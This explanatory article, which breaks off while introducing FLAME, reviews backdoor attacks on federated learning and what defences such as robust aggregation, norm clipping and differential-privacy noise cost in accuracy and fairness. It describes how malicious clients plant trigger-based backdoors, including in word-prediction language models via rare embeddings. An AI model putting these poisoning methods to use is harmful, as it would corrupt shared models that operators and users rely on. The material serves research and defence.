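# The accuracy cost of backdoor defences in federated learning

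## What is a backdoor in federated learning, and how is the cost of a defence measured?

Federated learning is a way of training one machine-learning model on data that stays in separate places, such as on millions of phones or at a dozen hospitals. Each phone or hospital, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which merges the results into a shared model. Google uses federated learning to train next-word prediction for its Gboard keyboard, and the bank WeBank uses it to train credit-risk models, according to *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025), a review of 50 papers on defences.

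The server has no access to the clients' data, so a dishonest client can train on falsified examples and plant a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer when an input contains a particular trigger, such as a small white square in the corner of a photograph. Some of the many defences almost eliminate the backdoor but make the model less accurate at its ordinary task. The measured loss of accuracy depends on the defence and, more than one might expect, on which two accuracy figures researchers compare.

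### One round of FedAvg

The standard method, federated averaging (FedAvg), includes no defence. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced it in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016).

Training runs in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server picks a random subset of the clients and sends them the current model, which is in practice a long list of numbers, the parameters $w_t$. Client $k$ trains that model for a few passes over its own data and ends up with slightly different parameters. The difference between the new parameters and $w_t$ is the client's update, $\Delta_k$. The clients send their updates back, and the server adds the weighted average to the old model:

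$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of training examples that client $k$ holds, and $n$ is the total over the clients in that round. Suppose three clients with 100, 100 and 200 examples would move a parameter by +0.2, +0.4 and −0.1. Their weights are ¼, ¼ and ½, so the parameter moves by +0.1. Some security papers weight every client equally, because a dishonest client could otherwise gain influence by overstating the size of its data set. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences, also uses equal weights.

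How often a client takes part depends on the type of federation. Khan and colleagues explain that in federations of phones and similar devices, the server samples a tiny fraction of thousands or even billions of clients each round, whereas a federation of companies or hospitals has up to about 100 members, and all of them join every round. An attacker who controls a hospital can therefore take part in every round, while one who controls a single phone may wait a long time to be selected.

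### Uneven data and the Dirichlet parameter

One phone holds mostly pictures of dogs, and another holds mostly pictures of food. McMahan and colleagues call such data non-IID (not independent and identically distributed), meaning that a single client's data set does not represent the whole population. Many defences look for updates that stand out, but unusual data can make an honest update stand out too.

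Researchers often simulate a federation by cutting up a public data set. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, did this with CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. They created 100 clients with 500 training images each and drew every client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random proportions that add up to one:

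$$q \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p)$$

In this formula, $q$ is the client's mix, $p$ is the population's mix, and the concentration parameter $\alpha$ controls how closely $q$ follows $p$. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the data more uneven. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, each client holds a single class, and as it grows very large, all clients hold the same mix. *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning* (2024) shows clients with only two or three classes each at $\alpha = 0.05$ and a much more balanced spread at $\alpha = 5$.

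Uneven data reduced FedAvg's accuracy even without an attacker or a defence. In the most skewed settings that Hsu and colleagues tried, its accuracy fell to 30.1%, compared with 86.0% for a model trained on the pooled data. A defence doesn't cause that loss, so its baseline has to be FedAvg on the same uneven data.

Papers use different values of $\alpha$, and Dao and colleagues found 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 in well-known work on backdoors. Papers also define $\alpha$ differently, so the same value can represent different degrees of unevenness. Hsu and colleagues divide $\alpha$ among the classes, while *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) gives each class the full $\alpha$ and describes 0.5 as severe unevenness. With ten equally common classes, 0.5 under the second convention is equivalent to 5 under the first.

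### How a backdoor gets in

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who controls a client, including its data and its whole training procedure. The client trains on a mixture of correctly labelled examples and examples that contain a trigger and have the attacker's chosen label. Its local model therefore learns both the ordinary task and a hidden rule that links the trigger to that label. The server then averages the client's update with all the others, which carries part of the hidden rule into the shared model.

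Averaging also dilutes the rule, but an attacker can compensate by enlarging the update or taking part many times. In one of the paper's experiments, an image classifier learned to label cars with a racing stripe as birds. A single malicious client, selected in a single round, brought the shared model to 100% accuracy on the backdoor task. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, eight compromised participants achieved 50% backdoor accuracy.

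The server usually checks accuracy on a test set, which reveals almost nothing about a backdoor because ordinary test images carry no trigger and so never activate the hidden rule. The attacker also trains on ordinary examples, which makes the malicious update useful for the main task and similar to an honest one. Small drops in accuracy are weak evidence for or against an attack. *STAIN-FL* (2026), a study of attacks on video anomaly detection, puts the natural fluctuation of accuracy under non-IID training at 2 to 3 points in each direction, and counts an attack as stealthy if the average drop stays below 5%. Some federations also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the combined update, so the server cannot inspect individual updates.

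Attacks differ mainly in the trigger:

- In a fixed-pattern attack, all malicious clients train on the same unchanging trigger, such as a white patch.
- In a distributed attack, each malicious client trains on one piece of the trigger, although Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, traced most of the reported advantage over a lone attacker to the extra attackers and little of it to the splitting.
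- In an edge-case attack, the trigger is a kind of input so rare that honest clients hardly ever train on it.
- In an optimised-trigger attack, the attacker uses the current shared model to compute a trigger that already resembles the target class.

A single-round attacker takes part once, typically with a greatly enlarged update, whereas repeated attackers send less conspicuous updates over many rounds.

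### The measures

Main-task accuracy is the share of trigger-free test inputs that the model gets right. A model can have high accuracy and still fail on rare classes, so some papers also report macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all classes with equal weight. In *When Does Trust Help?* (2026), a study of network intrusion detection, FedAvg had 73.9% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.296 out of 1.

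The attack success rate is the share of trigger-bearing test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. Most careful definitions leave out inputs that belong to the target class anyway. If the attacker wants "bird", a picture of a bird with a trigger on it is no evidence of anything. Lian and colleagues write the rate as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr\left[f(x \oplus g) = y^* \mid y \neq y^*\right]$$

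where $f$ is the model, $x \oplus g$ is the input $x$ with the trigger $g$ applied, $y$ is the true class and $y^*$ the attacker's target. Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, make the same exclusion. The definition in *MARS* (2025) does not. On a balanced ten-class test set, a perfectly clean model with 90% accuracy would then score about 9% from the target-class images alone.

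Even an ideal defence does not reduce the attack success rate to zero. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*, Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025) simulated a filter that removes every malicious update and keeps every honest one. The attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was still 2.06%, because any classifier sometimes mistakes other images for the target class. This baseline can be far higher with optimised triggers. Dao and colleagues measured rates of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before the attacker had poisoned anything. A low rate may also result from a weak test. About 30% of the papers that Khan and colleagues reviewed used only MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which attacks do poorly even with little defence, and 40% used simplistic attacks.

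Defences that filter also have a false positive rate, the share of honest clients that they wrongly exclude. An average can hide much higher rates for some clients. FedMAST, a filter built by Subramanian and colleagues, rejected 13.5% of honest updates across six experiments, but the rate for five clients' data was 69.2%. The model therefore had little chance to learn whatever was distinctive about those clients' data.

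The accuracy cost of a defence is then

$$\text{accuracy cost} = A_{\text{FedAvg}} - A_{\text{defended}}$$

where both terms are main-task accuracies, in the same setup, with no attacker. The unit is the percentage point. The range is wide. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) tested FLTrust, a defence in which the server scores each update against one computed from its own small, clean data set, and measured 97.62% and 97.66% in two attack-free runs, against 97.64% and 97.62% for FedAvg. That is a cost of nothing. At the other end, Xu and colleagues tested the robust learning rate, which reverses the change to any parameter on which too few clients agree. On CIFAR-100, a harder relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, FedAvg reached 64.29% and the defended system 44.34%. The cost is 19.95 points, close to a third of everything FedAvg got right.

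The definition specifies the "same setup" because baseline accuracy varies between experiments. On CIFAR-10, FedAvg without any attacker reached 89.47% in the experiments of Xu and colleagues and 74.01% in those of Dao and colleagues, who used a different network and more uneven data. Taking the baseline from one paper and the defended accuracy from the other could make the cost wrong by 15 points, even if the defence had no effect. A cost of a point or less, measured in one run, is also well within the normal fluctuation of non-IID training.

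### Three subtractions, three "costs"

Papers report at least three different differences as the price of a defence. The following numbers are invented, but nothing about them is unusual:

| Main-task accuracy | No attacker | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 90% | 82% |
| Defended system | 87% | 85% |

- The no-attacker comparison gives 90 − 87 = 3 points.
- The under-attack comparison gives 82 − 85 = −3 points, so the defence appears to improve the model.
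- The clean-baseline comparison sets the defended system under attack against FedAvg without an attacker, and gives 90 − 85 = 5 points.

All of these figures are correct for the same defence. The attack lowered FedAvg's accuracy by 8 points and the defended system's by 2. The clean-baseline figure of 5 points is therefore the 3 points lost to the defence itself plus the 2 lost to the attack. The under-attack figure is those 5 points minus the 8 that FedAvg lost.

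*FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) gives two of these separate names. "Fidelity" means the defended model matches FedAvg when nobody attacks, and "robustness" means the defended model under attack still matches FedAvg without an attack. The survey *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (2023) also uses a clean baseline for attacks that try to wreck the model outright.

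The measured cost of a defence can be negative. Subramanian and colleagues designed an attack specifically against their own filter, FedMAST. Under that attack, main-task accuracy was 85.72% with FedAvg and 94.77% with FedMAST, a cost of −9.05 points. This is good evidence that the filter helps when that attacker is present, but it doesn't show how the filter affects accuracy when all clients are honest, because the attack had lowered the FedAvg baseline. A cruder attack would lower that baseline further and make the cost of the same defence look even lower.

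The no-attacker comparison is the proper measure of accuracy cost. An operator who switches on a defence loses this accuracy in every round, whether or not there is an attacker, and the figure does not depend on the researcher's choice of attack. Dao and colleagues use this comparison for this reason, training the model from scratch with the defence in place and no malicious clients. The clean-baseline comparison is still useful to an operator who expects to be under attack much of the time and needs to know how accurate the model will be then.

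### When a low attack success rate means little

A defence can block a backdoor partly because it stops the model from learning much. In the extreme case, a classifier that labels every picture "frog" has an attack success rate of 0% if the attacker wanted "bird", but it is right only 10% of the time on ten equally common classes.

The robust learning rate on CIFAR-100 is a real example. Against Neurotoxin, an attack that hides the backdoor in parameters honest clients seldom change, Xu and colleagues recorded attack success rates of 0.04% and 0.00% at two levels of poisoning. Judged by that measure alone, the defence beats the ideal filter, which scored 0.62%. But the defended model classified only 29.07% and 29.73% of the triggered images correctly, where the ideal filter left 53.03% correct. (Against two other attacks the same defence mostly failed to block the backdoor in the first place.)

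The share of triggered inputs that a model classifies correctly is therefore a separate measure. Xu and colleagues call it robustness accuracy, *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) calls it recovery accuracy, and *BackdoorBench* (2024) calls it robust accuracy. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) covers clients that hold different information about the same people or objects, and uses a macro-F1 version called utility recovery.

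Suppose a sticker on a stop sign is meant to make a car's camera read "speed limit", and after the defence the camera reads "yield". This counts as a failed attack when measuring the attack success rate, although the car still does not stop. Accuracy on triggered inputs reflects such errors, but even a perfect defence will not raise it to main-task accuracy. With the ideal filter on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 85.60% on triggered images and 89.47% on clean ones, presumably because the trigger covers part of the picture.

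## Why can a defence lower accuracy even when nobody attacks?

Even when every client was honest, the robust learning rate defence lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by almost 20 points. Defences cause such losses in two main ways. Many suppress unusual updates, including those from honest clients with unusual data. Others alter the shared model's parameters, which encode the ordinary task as well as any backdoor.

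### Ten hospitals and a rare disease

Suppose ten hospitals train a model to diagnose patients from scans, and only two of them hold cases of a rare disease. One parameter of the model detects that disease. The eight hospitals without cases have no data that would change this parameter, so they send an update of 0 for it, while the other two send 1. FedAvg with equal weights moves the parameter by the mean, 0.2, and over many rounds the model learns to recognise the disease.

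Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a rule that limits the influence of unusual updates. Two common rules work out as follows:

- The median is the middle value. In order, the ten values are eight 0s and two 1s, so the fifth and sixth are both 0 and the median is 0.
- A trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values before averaging. Trimming 20% at each end removes both 1s and two of the 0s, and the mean of the remaining six values is 0.

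Under either rule the parameter never moves. The model never learns the disease, although all ten hospitals are honest.

Suppose the two hospitals were instead attackers who also send 1, because the same parameter would switch on a backdoor. The server would receive the same ten numbers, and both rules would again return 0. That would now be the right answer, whereas the right answer with honest hospitals was 0.2. A rule that uses only the updates must return the same value in both cases, so it must be wrong by at least 0.1 in one of them. A server that returns 0.1 learns the disease at half speed and lets in half of the backdoor.

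Real updates contain millions of numbers, and a malicious one will usually differ from an honest one somewhere. Filters rely on those differences, but honest updates also differ a great deal from each other. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction experiments, honest updates were almost at right angles to one another, so the direction of a malicious update didn't stand out.

If a third hospital had cases, the trimmed mean would keep one of the three 1s and return about 0.17, still below the true mean of 0.3. The median would stay at 0 until half of the hospitals had cases.

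### A limit that applies to every rule

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, turned this argument into a theorem. ("Byzantine" is the field's word for clients that may send anything at all.) Let $H$ be the set of honest clients. $L_i(w)$ is the training loss of client $i$, a measure of how badly a model with parameters $w$ fits that client's data, and $L(w)$ is the average over the honest clients. The gradient $\nabla L_i(w)$ lists how fast the loss changes with each parameter. In the simplest form of federated training, the gradient is what a client sends. Suppose that the honest gradients differ from their average by a limited amount, $\zeta^2$, at every $w$:

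$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H}\left\|\nabla L_i(w) - \nabla L(w)\right\|^2 \le \zeta^2$$

If a fraction $\delta$ of the clients is dishonest, then for any training method there are loss functions on which the final model $\hat{w}$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L(\hat{w})\right] - L^* \ge C\,\frac{\delta\,\zeta^2}{\mu}$$

where $L^*$ is the lowest value that $L$ can take, $C$ is a fixed constant, $\mu$ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over any randomness in the method. The unavoidable error grows with the share of dishonest clients and with the disagreement among honest ones. Longer training doesn't help, because the number of rounds does not appear in the bound.

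For some ordinary problems no finite $\zeta$ exists. In least-squares regression, for example, the gradients of two honest clients can drift apart without limit as the parameters grow. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, therefore replaced $\zeta^2$ with $G^2 + B^2\|\nabla L(w)\|^2$. $G$ covers disagreement that remains even at the best model, and $B$ controls how quickly disagreement grows away from it. For $m$ dishonest clients out of $N$, they proved that no method can guarantee an error $\varepsilon$ (the excess of $L(\hat{w})$ over $L^*$) unless

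$$\frac{m}{N} < \frac{1}{2+B^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon \ge \frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{m}{N-(2+B^2)\,m}\cdot G^2$$

With two dishonest clients out of ten, the middle fraction is 1/3 when $B^2 = 0$ and 1 when $B^2 = 2$. At $B^2 = 3$ the condition on the left fails, and no method can guarantee anything. Earlier theory had put this limit at half of the clients being dishonest, whatever data the clients held.

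The proof is similar to the hospital example. A group of $m$ clients has its lowest loss at a point far from zero, and all the other clients have theirs at zero. Either the distant group is honest and $m$ of the others are attackers, or the distant group are the attackers. The server receives the same information in both cases, so it must return the same model, which is badly wrong in at least one of them.

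Some rules lose more than they have to. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, give each aggregation rule $F$ a coefficient $\kappa$. For every group $S$ of $N-m$ clients, any of which might be the honest ones, the rule must satisfy

$$\left\|F(x_1,\dots,x_N) - \bar{x}_S\right\|^2 \le \frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\left\|x_i - \bar{x}_S\right\|^2$$

where $x_i$ is what client $i$ sends and $\bar{x}_S$ is the group's mean. In words, the squared error may be at most $\kappa$ times the variance within the group. The hospital numbers show what this demands when $m = 2$:

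1. Let $S$ be the eight hospitals that sent 0. Their variance is zero, so the rule has to return exactly 0.
2. Let $S$ be the two hospitals that sent 1 and six of the others. Their mean is 0.25 and their variance 0.1875. Returning 0 gives a squared error of 0.0625, a third of the variance.

So $\kappa$ can't be below 1/3 here, which matches the paper's general minimum, $m/(N-2m)$. Ignoring numerical constants, the paper's formulas give 0.44 for the trimmed mean, 1.33 for Krum (a rule that keeps only the update closest to its neighbours) and 1.78 for the median. As the share of attackers shrinks, the trimmed mean's coefficient falls towards zero, while the other two stay at about 1. The paper's remedy, which averages each update with its nearest neighbours before applying the rule, removes most of the excess over the minimum. The result for the rare disease is still 0, because step 1 applies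 to any rule that meets the definition for two attackers.

### From training loss to accuracy

These theorems are weaker evidence about backdoors than they may appear, because they cover the worst case, in which dishonest clients send whatever increases the overall loss most. An attacker planting a backdoor usually wants the main task to keep working. Karimireddy and colleagues say they are concerned with overall accuracy and describe targeted backdoors as an open problem.

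The bounds also concern training loss rather than accuracy. Loss can rise slightly without changing any classification, but it can also rise only slightly when the model stops recognising one rare class entirely, because rare cases contribute little to the average.

With no attackers, $\delta$ and the lower bound are both zero. Any accuracy lost then comes from the server not knowing that every client is honest. Karimireddy and colleagues require a robust rule to recover the exact average when $\delta = 0$, but they allow the rule to take $\delta$ as an input. An operator who doesn't know $\delta$ and trims 20% of the values at each end as a precaution discards honest clients' values in every round.

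### Early findings on honest clients

Experiments showed the problem before there was a theory to explain it. One proposed defence was to reject any client whose model scored badly on a test set. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this in 2018 on an image classifier that had already reached 91% accuracy, when filtering should have been easiest. Over 100 further rounds, 28 of 100 participants submitted a model with 10% accuracy at least once, no better than guessing among ten classes, though none did so every time. Their classes were unbalanced and their local training was aggressive, which averaging normally evens out. The paper concluded that excluding all such contributions would have produced a poor shared model, but it did not report a run that excluded them.

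In one test on word prediction with no attack, a model trained with a median-based rule reached 16.2% accuracy, compared with 19.3% for undefended averaging. The drop of 3.1 percentage points is about a sixth of the undefended model's accuracy.

In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) examined which clients a filter rejects. They collected photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which do not occur in CIFAR-10, and divided them between an attacker, who labelled them "truck", and ten honest clients, who labelled them correctly. Krum never selected an update from the attacker or any of the ten honest clients. Multi-Krum, which keeps several updates, occasionally accepted an honest one, but only when at least two of those ten clients took part in the same round.

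Krum uses only one client's update per round, so it leaves out most clients, but it can also be unfair to honest clients with unusual data. Wang and colleagues gave 90 clients evenly mixed data and gave an additional honest client 588 extra, correctly labelled pictures of WOW Airlines planes. Krum blocked the attacker but also rejected this client's updates as too different, and the shared model did poorly on those planes. Without a defence, the model worked better for that client but also learned the backdoor.

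### Who bears the loss

Karimireddy and colleagues trained models on handwritten digits with no attackers. In both the training and test sets, each class was about half as common as the one before, and each client held mostly one class of the training data. Averaging reached 98.75% accuracy, Krum 89.90% and the median 80.36%. The last two figures are about what a model would score if it recognised only the two or three most common digits, because the three largest classes make up about seven eighths of the test set.

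A better measure is the largest drop in any class's recall, the share of that class's examples that the model labels correctly. In *BOBA*, Bao and He (2022) compared each rule with plain averaging when there were no attackers and each client had only a few classes. The table includes their own rule, BOBA, and the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all updates.

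| Rule | MNIST accuracy | Largest recall drop | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Largest recall drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 90.7% | – | 70.2% | – |
| Trimmed mean | 76.7% | 72.3 points | 29.8% | 79.2 points |
| Multi-Krum | 89.3% | 20.1 points | 69.7% | 9.4 points |
| Geometric median | 90.2% | 6.1 points | 69.9% | 4.1 points |
| BOBA | 90.5% | 4.5 points | 69.6% | 2.6 points |

On MNIST, Multi-Krum lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, which many operators would accept, but recall on one digit fell by 20.1 points. With ten classes of similar size, that drop alone should lower overall accuracy by about 2 points, so recall on other digits must have risen. A drop of only a few points in the worst class means less, because the worst of ten classes will show some decline by chance.

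A rule that repeatedly favours some clients trains the model on their classes, which Bao and He call selection bias. They also derive a stricter requirement for robustness when clients hold different classes. Even if honest clients outnumber attackers overall, each class needs enough honest support to outweigh the attackers, who could otherwise take that class's place. By this standard, two hospitals with cases of a rare disease are too few in a federation that must withstand two attackers.

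In some applications the rare data belong to a minority group. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) cites work by Touat and colleagues showing that standard robust methods may filter out honest clients with rare data, which particularly affects minorities. *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair* (2025) found that three robust training methods can introduce unfairness. *Federated Generalised Variational Inference* (2025) proposes a robust method and acknowledges in its impact statement that the method may discard rare events representing minority groups.

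This is hard to correct because fairness methods often give more weight to the clients that the model serves worst, which enlarges their updates and makes a filter more likely to reject them. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) warns that if a federation also pays clients for their contributions, the payment scheme may punish honest clients who do not conform.

### Parameters that serve both tasks

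Some defences act on the model rather than the clients, for example by adding noise to its parameters or resetting some of them. This can lower accuracy even if every client has identical data.

A parameter's value is its starting value plus all the changes from past rounds. Suppose a parameter started at 0 and is now 1.0, with 0.6 from honest updates and 0.4 from malicious ones. The server has only the total, so resetting the parameter to 0 removes both contributions, and halving it leaves 0.3 of the honest contribution and 0.2 of the malicious one. If nobody has attacked, the whole 1.0 comes from honest updates, and the same reset removes only what the model learned from them.

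In *Fed-CBE*, Li, Shen and colleagues attribute the large accuracy losses of many removal methods to the "deep entanglement" of backdoor and main-task parameters. Their own defence periodically resets layers and then needs a further training step to restore performance on the main task. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had earlier reported that they knew of no way to separate the features important for a backdoor from those important for honest models, especially with non-IID data.

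Entanglement does not mean that a clean model must be less accurate. A theorem by Wang and colleagues shows why. Take one layer of a network with weights $W$, and let $x$ be the numbers that enter the layer for a given example. An attacker looks for a change $\Delta$ to the weights such that

$$\Delta x = 0 \ \text{ for ordinary examples}, \qquad \Delta x = v_x \ \text{ for backdoor examples}$$

where $v_x$ is whatever shift produces the wrong answer. Such a $\Delta$ exists if the vectors $x$ are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others. The backdoor then has no effect on any of the ordinary examples, and subtracting $\Delta$ would remove it at no cost to them. But the server doesn't know $\Delta$. It has to disturb the weights more broadly, and the accuracy loss comes from that imprecision. (Linear independence is a strong assumption, since it requires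 a layer at least as wide as the number of examples.)

Disturbing the whole model seems to damage rare knowledge first. When Wang and colleagues added increasing noise to the shared model, accuracy fell on CIFAR-10 as a whole and on its ordinary aeroplanes, but it fell further on the Southwest planes. Language models show a related pattern. In the word predictor that Bagdasaryan and colleagues attacked, 94% of the weights were word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, and a client updates only the embeddings of words in its own data. Few honest clients update the weights for a rare word, so a backdoor placed there lasts. Wiping those weights would barely lower overall accuracy, but people who use the word would lose what the model had learned about it.

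### Model size and the number of clients

A larger model can reduce the conflict between honest clients. If it is big enough to fit every honest client's data perfectly, all their gradients are zero at the same best model. $G$ is then zero, and so is the lower bound on the error. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can then reach the optimum despite attackers, if $B^2$ is small enough for the share of dishonest clients. In their MNIST experiments, widening the network lowered $B^2$.

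This doesn't help in the rare-disease example. Suppose again that two of the hospitals sending 0 are attackers, so the honest values are six 0s and two 1s. Their variance, 0.1875, is three times their squared mean, so with $G = 0$, $B^2$ must be at least 3. That is the smallest value of $B^2$ at which two dishonest clients out of ten defeat every method.

Extra capacity also makes a model easier to backdoor. Wang and colleagues attacked image classifiers of different widths and language models with 25 to 200 units per layer. The wide networks were easy to backdoor and the thin ones difficult, but the smaller models were worse at the main task, so choosing a small model as a defence also lowers accuracy.

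Adding clients only partly helps. In the error bound that Karimireddy and colleagues derived for their method, more clients reduce the part due to random noise in each client's gradient, but not the part due to disagreement between clients, which depends on $\delta\zeta^2$. If the federation grew to 100 hospitals and 20 had cases of the disease, the median and the 20% trimmed mean would both still be 0.

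The number of clients per round matters too, because most rules compare only the updates that arrive in the same round. Wang and colleagues drew ten of 200 clients each round. With ten honest clients holding Southwest pictures, random sampling picks two or more of them in only about one round in twelve, which helps to explain why Multi-Krum so rarely accepted their updates.

Honest clients that hold correctly labelled examples of the rare input directly counteract the backdoor, so they weaken it more than additional ordinary clients would. Late in training, according to Bagdasaryan and colleagues, honest updates mostly cancel out and barely affect the weights that hold a backdoor. In all five tasks that Wang and colleagues tested, the attack weakened as more of the correctly labelled examples went to honest clients, though it was still fairly strong when those clients held half of them. A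 filter that rejects such clients therefore also discards training data that would have weakened the backdoor.

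## What do clipping, noise and robustness certificates cost?

Norm clipping limits how far one client can move the shared model, without rejecting any client's update. In the rare-disease example, a limit of 0.5 on the length of each update would shrink the two 1s to 0.5 each. The average would then be 0.1, so the model would learn the disease at half speed and the backdoor would be only partly blocked.

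Some defences add random noise to a clipped model to weaken any part of the backdoor that remains. Others also provide a proof that an attack of limited size cannot change a given prediction. Both usually reduce accuracy more than clipping alone does.

### Norm clipping

The length, or norm, of an update is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With a bound $M$, the server replaces each update by

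$$\mathrm{clip}(\Delta_k) = \frac{\Delta_k}{\max\left(1,\ \|\Delta_k\|/M\right)}$$

Clipping leaves an update shorter than $M$ unchanged and shrinks a longer one to length $M$ without changing its direction. If $M = 2$, an inflated update of (30, 40), which has length 50, becomes (1.2, 1.6). Averaged with 29 others, it moves the model by 0.07 instead of 1.67. But an attacker can send twenty updates of length 1 over twenty rounds, and clipping changes none of them. It also removes four fifths of the effect of an honest update of length 10. Honest updates are usually longest when the model fits a client's data badly, so a small $M$ slows learning most for clients with unusual data.

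In an early test of clipping, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, 2019) trained a digit classifier on the handwriting of 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round. One malicious client took part in every round and tried to make the model read certain writers' 7s as 1s. Clipping updates to a maximum length of 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on main-task accuracy. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2, so clipping rarely changed them. A maximum of 5 did not stop the attack.

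On other tasks, honest and malicious updates were closer in length. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the test on Reddit comments, where a bound of 10 still left attack success rates of about 60% to 70% on three backdoors. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) describes an attack that changes only the parameters for rare words. A bound that preserved main-task performance slowed this backdoor slightly, but the backdoor ended up nearly as strong as without clipping. Tighter bounds weakened it further but also hurt main-task performance.

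A fixed bound is also hard to choose because the length of honest updates changes during training. *FTA* (2023), a study of an optimised-trigger attack, reports that lengths fluctuate when training starts from scratch, so it recalculated the bound in every round as the average length, excluding the largest and smallest updates. On three image data sets, this bound blocked earlier attacks but not the paper's own attack, which needs only short updates.

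### How long is the noise?

In the simplest scheme, the server adds an independent random number to every parameter, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each number has an expected square of $\sigma^2$, so for $d$ parameters the expected squared length of the noise is $d\sigma^2$, and

$$\|\text{noise}\| \approx \sigma\sqrt{d}$$

For a model with 11 million parameters, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 3,317, so noise of 0.001 per parameter has a length of about 3.3. If the server clips every update to length 1, their average can't be longer than 1, and the noise is more than three times as long as that average. *DOPA* (2025), a study of attacks by a single client, tested defences with a clipping bound of 1.0 and noise of 0.0015, which would have a length of about 5 in a model of this size.

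The model can survive this because the noise is spread thinly over 11 million directions. Its typical size is only 0.001 along the direction of the clients' average update, and the same along the direction of a malicious update, so it doesn't directly cancel a backdoor. The noise disturbs everything the model has learned, and the defence depends on the backdoor failing before the model's other abilities do. Over 100 rounds, independent noise adds up to ten times the length of one round's noise, or about 33 here, unless further training corrects it.

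### Weak and formal differential privacy

Clipping followed by Gaussian noise comes from differential privacy, a method for hiding whether any particular person's data went into a model. A training method $\mathcal{M}$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private at the level of clients if, for any two federations $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one client and any set $E$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D') \in E] + \delta$$

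A small $\varepsilon$ means that one client can barely change the result, which limits a malicious client as well.

In 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that in word prediction, clipping and noise strong enough to stop the backdoor also greatly reduced main-task accuracy. Sun and colleagues then proposed "weak" differential privacy, which uses just enough noise to stop the attack in tests and doesn't guarantee privacy. A clipping bound of 5 had failed on its own, but adding noise reduced the backdoor's success without hurting overall performance much. The paper's text gives 0.025 as the variance of the noise, while a figure gives it as the standard deviation. If it is the variance, the noise was about six times as large. Sun and colleagues' task was probably easier to defend than word prediction, since honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the 7s under attack.

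Weak noise reduced attack success less on other tasks. On the Reddit comments, adding it to clipping lowered attack success by only about five points. Against the rare-word backdoor, noise of 0.001 noticeably hurt performance on the main task and still left attack success at about 75%.

A formal privacy guarantee usually needs more noise. In the standard method, the server clips the updates of $m$ clients to length $S$, adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma S$ to their sum, and divides by $m$. With $\sigma = 1$, $S = 1$ and 1,000 clients, each parameter receives noise with standard deviation 0.001. With ten hospitals, the standard deviation is 0.1, and the total noise in an 11-million-parameter model has a length of about 330. A large federation of phones can therefore use a privacy guarantee whose noise would ruin a small federation's model.

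Accuracy falls further when each client adds its own noise before sending anything. In one test in *Local and Central Differential Privacy*, this lowered the backdoor's success rate to 10%, compared with 14% for weak noise, but reduced main-task accuracy to 67%. In a 2026 test on intrusion detection, however, formally private training reduced accuracy only slightly but did not stop the backdoor.

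Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, used the formal guarantee to certify predictions. Suppose that $\delta = 0$ and that, averaged over the randomness in training, a model gives the right class a confidence of 0.8 and the runner-up 0.1. Then $k$ malicious clients can lower the first figure and raise the second by a factor of at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$ each, so the prediction is safe as long as their ratio, 8, is larger than $e^{2k\varepsilon}$. This certifies the prediction against two malicious clients at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and four at $\varepsilon = 0.25$. But if the extra noise brings the confidences down to 0.4 and 0.3, the ratio is only 1.33, which is too low to certify the prediction against even one malicious client at either value of $\varepsilon$. In the experiments too, moderately strong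 privacy increased the number of certified predictions, and very strong privacy reduced it. Uneven data also reduced the number of attackers that the certificate could tolerate, because it made the model less accurate.

### FLAME

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, tried to reduce the amount of noise needed by first removing or shrinking the most harmful updates. In every round the server works through three steps:

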